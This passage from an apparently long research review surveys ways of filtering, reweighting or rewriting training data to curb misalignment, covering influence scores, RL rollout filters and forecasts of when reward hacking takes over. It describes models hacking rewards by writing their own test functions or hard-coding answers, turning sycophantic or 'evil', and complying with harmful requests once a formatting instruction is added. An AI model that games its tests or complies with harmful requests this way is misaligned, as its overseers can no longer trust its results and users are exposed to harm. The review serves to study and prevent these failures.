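| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

The filter did better than random deletion on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. Most of the differences are small, and the error bars for these experiments account for the choice of test questions but not for randomness in training. On Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the added misalignment, which suggests that two training runs on similar data can differ by more than the filter's apparent benefit.

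These conversations also contained little misalignment to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, the filter removed 26% of the added misalignment on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

Multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation, so Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the model under test and another rates its behaviour. On a scale of 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning, the model averaged 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the two trained versions was not statistically significant, even with 1,500 conversations for each version. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered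 one.

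## Filtering when the learner generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the learner produces its own training examples. It attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt (called a rollout), and an update makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely. Because the rollouts do not exist before training begins, a filter must either screen them between generation and update or select which tasks the learner attempts.

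### How one rollout changes the next ones

The effect of training on a rollout depends on its advantage, A, which measures how much better it scored than expected. For an answer y to a prompt x, the basic loss is −A log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the learner gives that answer. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. An insulting answer with a negative advantage therefore trains the learner not to insult people, and a filter that removed it for its wording would remove this training against insults.

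Two common algorithms are group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and it limits how far each round of updates can move the model's probabilities.

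Each update also changes the rollouts the learner generates next. This feedback can amplify reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might overwrite the tests that check its program.

Suppose a learner either hacks a task, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. It hacks with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and with a learning rate of 1 the average update raises θ by p(1 − p). If p starts at 1%, it takes about 110 updates to reach 50%, but if training on one early rollout raises p to 2%, it takes only about 60 more. Training on a hack makes the learner generate more hacks to train on, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

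### Filtering one round at a time

Hu and colleagues, in *A Snapshot of Influence*, set this feedback aside by scoring the records of a single round, which are fixed once the learner has generated them. In a game, a record is one action and the situation in which the learner took it. In their language-model experiment, it is a whole answer. Their behaviour measure is the average of A log π over the round's own records, so it rises when better-than-average actions become more likely. Their method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), repeats four steps:

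1. Generate a round of records with the current learner.
2. Use the TracIn dot product to estimate how much training on each record would raise the behaviour measure.
3. Drop a chosen share of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. Update the learner on the remaining records and begin the next round.

The method uses the same records for training and evaluation, so it relies on errors in individual advantages averaging out. In a small grid world, the records with the worst scores often had misleading advantages, such as a positive advantage for moving away from the goal.

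Across six games and control tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. Dropping a similar number of records at random made training worse. The best share to drop varied by task, as the average reduction in training rounds shows:

| Task | Drop 12.5% of negative records | Drop 25% | Drop 50% | Drop all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.7% | 32.7% |
| Acrobot | 29.2% | 35.1% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
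| MiniGrid | 67.5% | 60.3% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| LunarLander | 28.2% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

Dropping every negative record was best for MiniGrid by this measure, but on LunarLander it lost most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues also found that dropping them all often made training less stable and lowered final performance. They suggest that the effects of records do not simply add up, which is the same problem that Shapley values and pair terms are meant to address.

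They then trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. IIF dropped about half of the answers in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It also needed fewer rounds, so the total runtime fell to about a quarter, and the model ended up less toxic than with ordinary PPO. The improvement also held on different prompts when measured with a separate toxicity detector.

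### Following an effect into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate what would happen if the learner skipped one record and then continued through several more rounds, generating new rollouts along the way. Let δ be the resulting change in the parameters. Removing record z from a batch of b records cancels its part of the update, so δ starts as (η/b)∇ℓ(z). Each later update changes it to

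δ′ = (I − ηH)δ + Bδ₀

The first term is the optimisation effect, which makes the change fade or grow as it does in ordinary training. The second is the sampling effect. It depends on δ₀, the value of δ when the learner generated the current round:

Bδ₀ = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) [∇log P(x) · δ₀], summed over the records x in the batch

P(x) is the probability of generating x, and the bracket estimates the relative change in P(x). If the bracket is 0.1, the learner generates x about 10% more often, so the formula gives 10% more weight to x's effect on the parameters. The sampling term is zero in the round that contained z, because the learner had already generated that round's records. The forecast is the dot product of the final δ with the gradient of the behaviour measure. As with metagradients, one backward pass scores every record.

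In LunarLander, where the learner controls a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found that some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. The local scores also tended to overrate actions from late in an episode. On two simulated walking tasks, the linear datamodeling scores over two rounds were 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, and 0.19 and 0.22 for RL-IF. RL-IF did better, but it still predicted little of what happens after retraining.

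Leaving out the sampling term made almost no difference on those two tasks. It mattered more in FrozenLake, a grid world where the learning rate was higher and the loss was flatter. There, the correlation with measured effects was 0.69 for the full formula, 0.46 without the sampling term and 0.54 for TracIn, although the last two figures are imprecise. The sampling term could also matter when a language model discovers a reward hack, because a rare behaviour then becomes common, but no one has tested how much.

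The RINSE filter leaves out the sampling term to save computation. It trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds, then returns to the starting parameters and retrains without the worst records. Across six tasks, RINSE needed about 43% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO. But scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer, so RINSE saved time on four tasks and took longer on the other two.

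On the toxicity task, RINSE looked two rounds ahead and dropped 10% of the records. It reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as IIF with the same share dropped. When Liu and colleagues compared models at equal toxicity, the filtered model's text was no less fluent or varied.

Looking further ahead stopped helping after four or five rounds. On one of the walking tasks, dropping half or all of the negative records gave a worse final result than dropping none.

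### Choosing prompts before generating answers

A filter can prevent unhelpful rollouts by choosing prompts before the learner answers them. But scoring a prompt exactly requires fresh answers from the current learner, which are slow to generate. In one setup in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), generating a batch took 320 seconds and computing its gradients took 36.

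Zhu and colleagues' method, CROPI, instead generates answers once, with the starting model, and reuses them. It corrects for later changes in the learner by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its original probability. It then scores every prompt in the pool by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on up to 100 validation problems. It trains the learner on the highest-scoring 10% and repeats the selection with the updated learner.

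On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way needed 2.66 times fewer steps than one trained on the whole pool. Training was 2.16 times as fast, including the time spent on selection. After 1,000 steps, the model's average accuracy on the benchmarks that supplied the validation problems was only slightly higher, at 70.3% compared with 69.4% for the full pool.

The stored answers limit what the method can forecast. If the starting model always solves a problem or never does, all its answers earn the same reward, so the gradient is zero. Similarly, a prompt might look harmless because the starting model never hacks it, even though the learner will discover a hack later. Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematical performance.

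### Comparing rollouts with one another

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, use no validation data. Their dynamic trajectory valuation (DTV) drops a rollout if its gradient points against the average gradient of its batch:

score(j) = gⱼ · (1/b) Σ gᵢ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of rollout j, and the sum covers all b rollouts in the batch. The method assumes that most gradients in the batch point in a useful direction. The average includes gⱼ itself, which adds ‖gⱼ‖²/b to the score, so a rollout with a very large gradient can score high enough to be kept for that reason alone. A second version leaves gⱼ out of the average.

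Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. They also repeated the training with the reward rankings disturbed in 20% of the groups of answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs:

| Method | Correct rewards | Disturbed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| GRPO, 5% of rollouts dropped at random | 52.1% | 41.0% |
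| DTV | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| DTV without the rollout's own gradient | 54.2% | 52.3% |

Results varied widely between runs with random dropping but were fairly consistent with both versions of DTV. On harder competition problems, accuracy was 10.6% with ordinary GRPO, 9.2% with DTV, and 13.3% with the version of DTV that leaves out the rollout's own gradient. Each of these accuracies comes from a single training run, so the differences may be noise.

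They also applied both versions to preference pairs. When they corrupted 40% of the pairs, the second version had the highest final accuracy, but that was only 52.0%, barely better than guessing. None of these experiments measured misaligned behaviour.

### When the reward favours the bad behaviour

The toxicity experiments targeted unwanted behaviour, but the reward already penalised toxic text, so filtering only helped the learner become less toxic sooner. In reward hacking, the reward favours the unwanted behaviour. IIF and RINSE derive their behaviour measures from the reward, so they would tend to score a successful hack as helpful and keep it.

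DTV has a similar weakness. If only one of 16 answers to a prompt earns a reward, that answer has an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others has −0.26. If the rewarded answer is a hack, its large gradient helps protect it from being filtered out. Once most of the rewarded answers are hacks, DTV might start dropping the honest ones that conflict with them.

A filter meant to stop reward hacking therefore needs a reference that does not depend on the flawed reward. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses worked solutions that people prefer. The method drops every rollout whose PPO gradient opposes the gradient of the loss on those solutions, and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. One aim is to remove rollouts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a reward for correct answers does not penalize.

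Across five models, the share of exactly correct answers on GSM8K was 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO. Shu and colleagues also report less unfaithful reasoning. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the worked solutions, which PPO did not have as a guide.

Better performance doesn't show that a filter can find the rollouts that taught a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests for that ability by planting a harmless behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training introduced the association, and a bonus reward then reinforced it in some of the early rollouts.

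In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rollouts that had received the bonus made the behaviour less common by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. A perfect filter would therefore have found rollouts whose removal made the behaviour less common.

About 40% of the records that gradient scores ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking records by the size of their gradients, without reference to any behaviour, did about as well. GRPO produces large gradients when the rewards within a group differ, and the bonus created such differences. The scores identified the training steps in which the learner had learned something, but every rollout in a step had the same score.

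Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts, using new ones from saved checkpoints because the training logs did not include the original text. An answer's fluency under the model predicted the planted behaviour at least as well as the gradients did. After a correction for fluency, the gradient scores separated the two kinds of rollout with an AUROC of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. Generating another set of rollouts from the second model lowered its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. The gradients of the planted word itself were more consistent across runs, which suggests a filter might do better by scoring individual tokens.

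### Predicting when hacking will take over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts reward hacking over a whole training run. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Before training starts, its simulator predicts the onset from the training recipe, which includes the starting model, the order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate.

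They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems in two environments, each with a known loophole. In the first, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests() but does not show it, so a model can write its own version that accepts a wrong answer. In the second, a program can earn the full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. A detector labels every rollout as correct, hacking or other.

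The simulator contains no language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of the three outcomes, which it first estimates from the untrained model's answers. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Select the prompts that the recipe would use at this step.
2. Draw outcomes for their rollouts from the stored probabilities.
3. Convert the rewards into advantages, as GRPO does.
4. Update the stored probabilities for every prompt, including those not selected.

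The last step represents how a hack spreads. Each prompt has a learned "sender" vector u and a learned "receiver" vector v for hacking, and another pair for correct answers. Reinforcing a hack on prompt i shifts the log-odds of hacking on prompt j by an amount proportional to

A (uᵢ · vⱼ)

If the dot product is positive, a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacks on the other more likely. If a prompt leads to a hack 1% of the time and a failure otherwise, raising the log-odds of a hack by 1 increases its chance to 2.7%. Correct answers can also affect hacking on other prompts, through their own sender vectors. Another term strengthens or weakens the shifts that have already built up.

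The researchers fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model and ran each recipe ten times to check. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onsets. Onset varies so much between runs that using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave a larger error, 23.5%, and a lower correlation, 0.67.

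One of the eight recipes had no error under either method, perhaps because hacking never took over during training. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still well below the average for the five real runs.

The starting model's hacking rate was not enough to predict the onset, and in one comparison the model that hacked more at first reached it later. Generating more rollouts per prompt could make the onset earlier. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of containing a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 23% in a batch of 256 rollouts and 64% in a batch of 1,024. Training on easy problems first also tended to make the onset earlier, possibly because correct answers to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with hacks.

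The simulator can guide two kinds of filtering. In one, developers use it to rank prompts by how strongly a hack on each would spread, then inspect or repair the worst ones. In the environment with visible examples, the three highest-ranked prompts had produced shortcuts such as a program that returned memorised answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. Clear memorising was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated training.

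Developers can also keep every prompt and change the order. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used the simulator to choose four orderings and then trained real models on them. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orderings. Accuracy before that point, counting only correct answers without a hack, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one run of the larger model took 49, so the method saves computation once a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes. But it needs a detector for the hack, and the new recipe must use the same pool of prompts as the reference runs. It also cannot predict that the larger model will exploit a loophole the smaller model never found.

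## Removing misalignment that comes from identifiable examples

Several studies have scored the examples in a fixed dataset, removed or edited some of them, and retrained the model. Many of these methods compute the scores with a model that has already trained on the data, so they can guide a second training run but do not forecast the results of the first.

### Datasets that are half flawed

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence and three other scoring methods on four datasets, each with equal numbers of normal and flawed answers. The flawed answers contained extreme political opinions with invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, and a language model rated the resulting models from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. They then removed the examples that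 the scoring methods ranked highest or lowest and retrained.

| Method | Results on Qwen | Results on Llama | Model used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Reduced both traits, but less than Concept Influence | Worse than the three methods that use a concept vector | Already fine-tuned on the data |
| Concept Influence | Best for evil on all four datasets | Better than influence functions | Already fine-tuned on the data |
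| Projection difference | Best for sycophancy on opinions and medicine, less reliable for evil on mathematics | Better than influence functions | Not yet fine-tuned |
| Plain projection | Good for evil on opinions and medicine, sometimes failed on mathematics | Good, especially for sycophancy on opinions and medicine | Not yet fine-tuned |

The two projections are therefore the only real forecasts in the table. They did worst on the mathematics data, where incorrect answers show little malice for a projection to detect. The gradient methods did better on this dataset, but their test answers came from the fine-tuned model, so they used examples of misbehaviour that the data had already caused.

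Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on the whole dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples. Part of this increase is expected because half of the full dataset is normal answers, which dilute the flawed ones. To find out whether some flawed examples do more damage than others, researchers need a dataset in which every example is flawed.

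### When every example is flawed

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which they fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. To compute influence scores, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions from the misaligned model and had another model rate them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question, which cancels features all the answers share, such as the format of advice. They repeated each retraining 12 times with different random choices.

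After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Some examples were therefore more harmful than others, but the model was still badly misaligned after the most influential ones were removed.

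A random 5% of the examples was enough to misalign the model slightly more than the full dataset did. Choosing the 5% by score instead gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%. A filter that removes a fixed share of such a dataset can't solve the problem, however well it ranks the examples, because the examples it keeps are enough to cause the behaviour.

Paulo and colleagues compared the influence scores, which estimate how much damage each example will do, with WildGuard, a classifier that recognises harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labelled all the training examples as harmful, so they ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the highest-ranked ones made no significant difference. In a separate test with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC), but filtering with it worked no better.

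The researchers could not identify what made some examples worse. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these properties changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. Models trained on the least influential 20% also learned less of the bad advice, giving misaligned answers to slightly under 80% of questions in the training domain, down from about 95%. Some examples may therefore cause less misalignment outside that domain simply because models learn less from them overall.

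### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Real datasets usually contain much less flawed data. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from 0.5 to about 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples with the lowest plain projections gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may be partly due to using less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data.

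In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examines a larger effect in the preference data of Olmo 2. It found that the 7-billion-parameter model became more willing to comply with harmful requests during DPO, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction. For example, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied in 95% of attempts, compared with none before DPO. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

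To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers built a vector for this particular behaviour:

1. Write 8,000 harmful requests and add formatting instructions. Keep the 150 for which only the model trained with DPO complied, and only when the instruction was present.
2. Run both models' answers to these requests through the model from before DPO. Subtract its average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer.
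3. Average the 150 differences to obtain a vector v.
4. For each preference pair, subtract the activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen answer.
5. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and v.

This score resembles the projection difference but uses the rejected answer in place of the learner's own. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

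Goodfire removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the same starting model. On 120 requests from real users, the rate of harmful answers fell by 63%. For comparison, Goodfire tested random removal, a gradient method adapted from LESS, and a language model that rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. Goodfire's method gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the gradient method and the language model did better at the smallest number of removed pairs tested.

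| Method | Cost of scoring all the pairs | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's vector | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 | Answers from a model already trained on the pairs |
| Gradient method | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 | The same 150 requests, and a trial run on 5% of the pairs |
| Language model | About $500 | Only the text of the pairs |

The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the vector. Finding the 150 requests required sampling 3.2 million answers and rating each with GPT-5-mini. At the language model's average cost per rating, this step alone would cost about $2,100. The vector is still cheaper for a developer who reuses it on many datasets.

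Goodfire's method derives its vector from the finished model's harmful answers, so it is not a forecast. The researchers noticed the behaviour only after DPO, and few people would have thought to test that combination of request and instruction beforehand. Ai2, which develops Olmo, notes that researchers could trace increased compliance to individual examples because Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected answers.

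### Swapping the labels

Once a developer has found a harmful preference pair, they can swap its chosen and rejected answers instead of removing it. When Goodfire did this to the top 30,000 pairs, the harmful behaviour fell by 78%, compared with 63% for removal.

The DPO loss for one pair explains why swapping can have a larger effect:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

Here m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. At the start of training m is 0, and the derivative of the loss with respect to m is −1/2, so training initially raises m. Removing the pair changes the derivative to 0, and swapping the labels changes it to +1/2. Swapping therefore changes the initial training signal twice as much as removal does.

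Swapping the chosen and rejected answers makes sense only if the original label was wrong. GPT-4o had rated answers from 20 language models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen one. Many high-ranking pairs look mislabelled, but in one of them the chosen answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would allow. Swapping that pair teaches the model to refuse such requests. Both interventions slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, and swapping also slightly reduced performance on GSM8K.

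Goodfire achieved its largest reduction, 84%, by removing every pair that contained an answer from any of four language models. If the 20 models had contributed equally, this filter would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% when removing the top 30,000. Even so, the result suggests that a developer may be able to fix such a problem by changing which models the answers come from, without deciding which individual pairs are harmful.

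### Penalising toxic text

Ordinary text has no rejected answer to swap, but a developer can train a model to make a passage less likely. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this in *IF-Guide* after finding that filtering with plain influence functions worked poorly. In the filtering test, they trained a small Pythia language model on one billion tokens of web text, removed the examples with the most influence on toxic completions, and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 21%.

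They attributed the failure partly to common words and punctuation, which receive high scores without having anything to do with toxicity. Scoring whole documents also hides short toxic passages in otherwise harmless text. IF-Guide changes the procedure as follows:

1. Train a model on the corpus, or use a smaller proxy model.
2. Compute the average gradient for a set of toxic completions and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones.
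3. Use this difference and EK-FAC to score every token in the corpus.
4. Rank the documents by how many tokens score in the top 1% and by the sum of those scores.
5. Go down the ranking and mark these tokens, plus one neighbour on each side, until the marked tokens make up 2% of the corpus.
6. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked tokens.

If T is the set of marked tokens in a document, the new loss is

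L = −Σ log p(xⱼ), over tokens outside T, + λ Σ log p(xⱼ), over tokens in T

where p(xⱼ) is the probability that the model gives token j after reading the tokens before it. With λ = 0, the model never trains to predict the marked tokens. With λ = 1, each of them has a data weight of −1, so training makes it less likely.

The researchers tested how to choose the text separately from how to treat it. The table gives results for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic, and lower perplexity is better.

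| Text selected by | Treatment | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | None | 57.5% | 20.8 |
| Toxicity classifier | Replaced with clean text | 33.4% | 20.6 |
| Toxicity classifier | Penalised | 21.1% | 88.4 |
| Plain influence scores | Penalised | 43.4% | 21.0 |
| IF-Guide | Ignored in training | 26.3% | 20.8 |
| IF-Guide | Penalised | 8.5% | 21.9 |

Penalising the tokens IF-Guide selected left about a third as much toxicity as ignoring them. The penalty reduced toxicity much less when plain influence scores selected the tokens, and it ruined the model's ability to predict text when the classifier selected whole passages. Mistakes in selection therefore do more harm when the treatment is stronger. Setting λ above 1 also made training unstable, probably because a model can keep lowering the loss by making the selected tokens ever less likely.

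The penalty reduced fluency more in larger models. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to their small training set and expect the method to work better with more data. Applying the penalty during further training of an existing model raised perplexity by at most 6.5%, and this approach worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

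IF-Guide may not keep a model from learning about toxicity. Coalson and colleagues found a direction in a trained model's activations that corresponds to toxic text. When they subtracted this direction, the model produced toxic completions for every prompt they tested. This suggests that IF-Guide's penalty teaches the model to avoid toxic text, which still requires the model to represent it internally.

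### Rewriting the answer

For fine-tuning data, a developer can also keep the prompt and replace the answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared this with deleting or upweighting the same examples. Their main target was a desirable behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples from Tulu 3, scored the examples with EK-FAC, and selected the 1,600 predicted to strengthen the behaviour most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most.

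One of the supposedly harmful examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer confidently compared them. Deleting such examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones should have made the model decline more often. Neither worked reliably, and some changes had the opposite effect. Varying the weights or the number of examples did not produce a consistent pattern either.

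Replacing the answers with statements such as "I cannot determine this" worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random answers rewritten | "Helpful" answers rewritten | "Harmful" answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
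| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The influence scores had some value, because rewriting the selected examples had more effect than rewriting random ones. But rewriting examples from either end of the ranking made the models decline more often. The scores were better at finding prompts related to the behaviour than at predicting whether the original answers helped or harmed it.

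Rewriting an example can succeed where deleting it fails. Suppose the original answer moves the model towards the unwanted behaviour by 1 unit, and a corrected answer would move it away by 5. Deleting the example changes the total by 1, while rewriting it changes the total by 6. Deletion has even less effect if many other examples teach the same behaviour, as another team found when it filtered for a range of behaviours in Olmo 3.

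Rewriting answers works better when the originals teach the wrong behavior. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by projecting their activations onto a direction for unanswerable questions. Replacing the answers in these examples with refusals had little effect, probably because many were already refusals. Replacing them with compliant answers made the model decline much less often. A score based on topic alone can therefore select examples that already teach the desired behavior.

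However, the rewritten answers were generic refusals, and the models also became more likely to decline questions they could have answered. Overall accuracy in deciding when to answer barely changed. For the larger Olmo 2 model, it was 70.1% before rewriting the "harmful" examples and 70.0% after.

The trade-off was worse when the researchers applied the method to safety refusals in the same model. Replacing the answers in the most "helpful" examples with refusals raised the model's score on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left it at 0.80. But its score on XSTest, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. A better rewrite would answer the harmless part of a request and decline only the harmful part, but Luo and colleagues used fixed templates. To write such answers, the developer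 must also know the right behaviour, which they can't learn from influence scores.

### Using scores from another model

A developer could still use influence scores as forecasts by computing them on a small proxy model and using them to filter the training data for a larger one. The evidence that this works is mixed.

IF-Guide transferred well between models. Using a different proxy model changed the measured toxicity by less than 5 percentage points, even though any two models agreed on only about 45% of the marked tokens. A 160-million-parameter proxy scored a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 145 hours for the billion-parameter Llama model without the other speed improvements. Luo and colleagues also used the ranking from the smallest Olmo 2 model to choose which answers to rewrite for the other three. The effects varied but were generally much larger than those of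 rewriting random examples.

Scores for bad advice transferred less well between models. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from two copies of the same model, trained with different random seeds, correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the career and education advice. Filtering Olmo 3's data with another model's scores was generally less effective than using its own. Scores from models in the same family were not clearly more similar than scores from models in different families.

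The type of data may explain the difference. Toxic passages and unanswerable questions stand out from the rest of a dataset, so different models can find many of the same ones. When every example is bad advice, the filter has to rank them by how much each will damage a particular model, and a proxy may rank them differently.

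## Behaviours that no small set of examples carries

A filter may be able to find the examples that lead a model to produce toxic passages or bad medical advice, but many other behaviours appear during ordinary fine-tuning with no obvious examples behind them. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven of these from Olmo 3 by filtering its fine-tuning data, and made clear progress with only one. Such failures matter for safety because most safety-relevant behaviours in the Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026).

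### A control with a known cause

Rosser and Lee first checked that their scoring methods could find harmful examples at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. They then scored all 12,000 examples in four ways:

- **EK-FAC**, the approximation to influence functions.
- **An activation method** adapted from Goodfire's. It measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on an example, and compares this with the shift on questions that bring out the behaviour.
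- **A probe**, which is a logistic regression on activations. It learns to separate synthetic answers that show the behaviour strongly from answers that show the opposite.
- **A language-model judge**, Gemini 3 Flash, which reads each example and scores it from −5 to 5.

For each method they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

| Examples removed | Share of them that were flawed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
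|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Top half by activation method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Top half by probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Top half by judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| All the financial advice | 100% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling error. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the flawed examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Some flawed examples may do more damage than others, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad advice, though chance variation between training runs could also explain the difference between the two methods. The judge did best and uses only the text, so a developer could apply it before any training.

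This test was easy because half the data was flawed, a reader could see the flaws, and Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many examples as there were flawed ones. It shows that the methods work when a behaviour has a distinct source.

### Seven behaviours from ordinary data

For the main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that its developers used to teach it to reason and answer questions. They looked for behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before and settled on seven:

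- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

The researchers wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. Then they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

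Removing a targeted 10% of the examples did no better than removing a random 10% for any behaviour except refusal, and at 25% targeting rarely did better. The one apparent success came when the probe selected examples that cite ethical frameworks. But that retrained model's scores on all the other behaviours were also close to those of the model before fine-tuning, so the training had probably gone badly.

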